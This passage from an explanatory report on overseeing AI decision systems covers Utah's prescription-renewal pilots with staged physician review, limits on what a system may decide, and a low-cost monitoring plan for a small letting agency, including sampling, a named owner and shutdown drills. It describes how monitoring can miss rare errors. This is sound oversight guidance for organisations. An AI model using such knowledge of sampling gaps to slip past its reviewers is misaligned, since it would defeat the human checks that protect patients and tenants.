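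The organisation pays for the AI system and the reviewers at the same time, possibly for months. One example is Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication before the AI handles that class alone. About 10 percent of later renewals go to a random safety review, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months, a practitioner still had to authorise every request. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and the company had rated its disagreements with clinicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most. The office did not yet have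 robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages.

Before the launch, Doctronic had told regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in all but four of 500 urgent care cases, or 99.2 percent. But urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription for a chronic condition. Evidence for a later stage should come from the task that the system will do.

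The main objection is that real patients bear the risk while the state collects evidence. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot in a letter of 20 April, partly because the state had not consulted it. The board warned that the AI would authorise renewals without adequate clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each agreement is "a controlled test to assess safety and governance practices". The state refused to suspend the pilot but removed two drugs from its list.

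Having a physician approve every early request protects patients well, but after 250 cases without harm in a class of medication, a harm rate as high as 1.2 percent is still plausible. The test also has no obvious way to show whether patients do better than they otherwise would have. To find out, the state would need to compare them with similar patients who renewed their prescriptions through a doctor.

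Utah has since strengthened its process. Nolla met the licensing board before its pilot began, and a physician the board chose oversees the prescription reviews. The state is also bringing in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Independent checks matter because a company that reports its own agreement rate has a financial interest in reaching the next stage.

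### Limits on what the system may do

An organisation can also keep some decisions with humans. Nolla's app cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and Doctronic's excludes pain management drugs, ADHD medications and injectables. Such restrictions are most valuable where an organisation cannot measure outcomes well, because they limit how severe each harm can be even if monitoring fails completely.

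The benefits agency could let its model approve claims but not deny them. If the model proposes to deny 100 of the 500 daily claims, adjudicators would need about 17 hours a day to review those denials properly, which is the work of roughly two full-time staff. The model could still wrongly approve some claims, which costs the agency money and can hurt claimants if the agency later demands repayment.

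Limits exclude people whom the system could have helped, but their main weakness is that organisations tend to relax them after a good start. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that he hopes to extend the service to patients from the age of 13 if the data support it. That may prove reasonable, but a clean record with adults is limited evidence about teenagers, so each extension should begin with its own period of full review.

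### The cost of withholding a better system

Keeping people in charge can also cause harm. Suppose adjudicators wrongly deny 3 percent of 10,000 monthly claims and the model would wrongly deny 1 percent. Every month the agency delays handing decisions to the model, 200 more people lose benefits they are owed, or 1,200 in six months. Even if a bad update later doubled the model's error rate to 2 percent, the model would still wrongly deny fewer claims than the staff.

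Nolla makes a similar argument about access to care. According to its figures, reported in KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days, 11 counties have no dermatologist, and only about 10 percent of Utahns with acne ever see one. An executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, told KPCW that up to 40 percent of today's providers will have retired by 2035. Without the app, many patients may therefore get no specialist care. But some would have gone to a family doctor or bought a treatment at a pharmacy, so the benefit is smaller than the dermatology figures suggest.

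The argument is strong when an organisation has measured both error rates in the same way, but often it has measured neither. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations in real cases, but this cannot show that the app is better than the clinicians. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, doubts that AI tools practising alone could meet the standards required of doctors. A fair test would compare how patients fare under the app and under doctors. Both Nolla and the association, which lobbies for doctors, have an interest in the result.

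A model that is better on average can still be worse for one group, such as seasonal farm workers. The agency could then use the model for everyone else while adjudicators handled the farm workers' claims.

### What a small organisation can do

A small organisation can cover the basics of monitoring in about a day a month, though it can't match the scale of a state or a large company. For example, a letting agency with 15 staff might use an AI system to sort 600 repair requests a month from its rented homes into "urgent" and "routine".

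The agency should start with an inventory of every AI system it uses, including AI features built into other software. One page is enough if it lists what each system decides, who it could harm and which company supplies it. The agency might discover that its tenant-screening software has started to score applicants. That software deserves more attention than the tool that drafts the agency's newsletter.

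Each system also needs a named owner. For repairs, this should be the property manager, who can recognise a dangerous request, rather than whoever looks after the computers. The owner needs the authority to switch the system off without a meeting, and a deputy to cover holidays.

Once a month, the owner should draw a random sample of 50 requests that the system marked as routine, because the most dangerous error is marking a gas leak as routine. At four minutes each, this takes a little over three hours. The owner should read the tenant's message before looking at the system's answer, and check whether the repair happened. If 5 percent of the routine requests were really urgent, the sample would have a 92 percent chance of containing at least one. If the figure were 0.5 percent, the chance would be only 22 percent. The agency should therefore also have someone read every message that mentions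 gas, smoke or flooding, whatever the system decides.

Tenants need a simple way to reach a person, such as a phone number on every automatic reply. Staff should record each complaint in one place with the date and the decision it concerns, so the owner can see when three tenants report the same problem.

The agency should also practise stopping the system, since many organisations do not know how quickly they could do this. Twice a year, the owner could switch it off on a quiet morning, send all requests to an ordinary inbox and time the changeover. The test would also show whether staff still know how to sort requests themselves.

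The contract with the vendor should require notice before the model changes, a version number on each decision, access to the records, and prompt warning of faults that other customers have found. Nolla's reporting duties to Utah, which include figures on how often physicians agree with the app, are a useful model. A firm of 15 people has little power to negotiate, but it can ask for these terms before it buys and choose a vendor that already offers them. Small firms could also ask for them jointly through a trade association.

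Outside help may become easier to find. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, point out that many organisations lack the resources to design their own assessments. They published materials that include a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions and a template for the final report. They tried these on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing assistance tool at a government agency, and interviewed six experts. The materials are for assurance professionals, and neither trial involved a small organisation, so the letting agency would probably use only the responsibility chart and a few of the questions. A yearly outside assessment could find weaknesses in the agency's monitoring, but someone on its own staff would still have to read the 50 requests each month.
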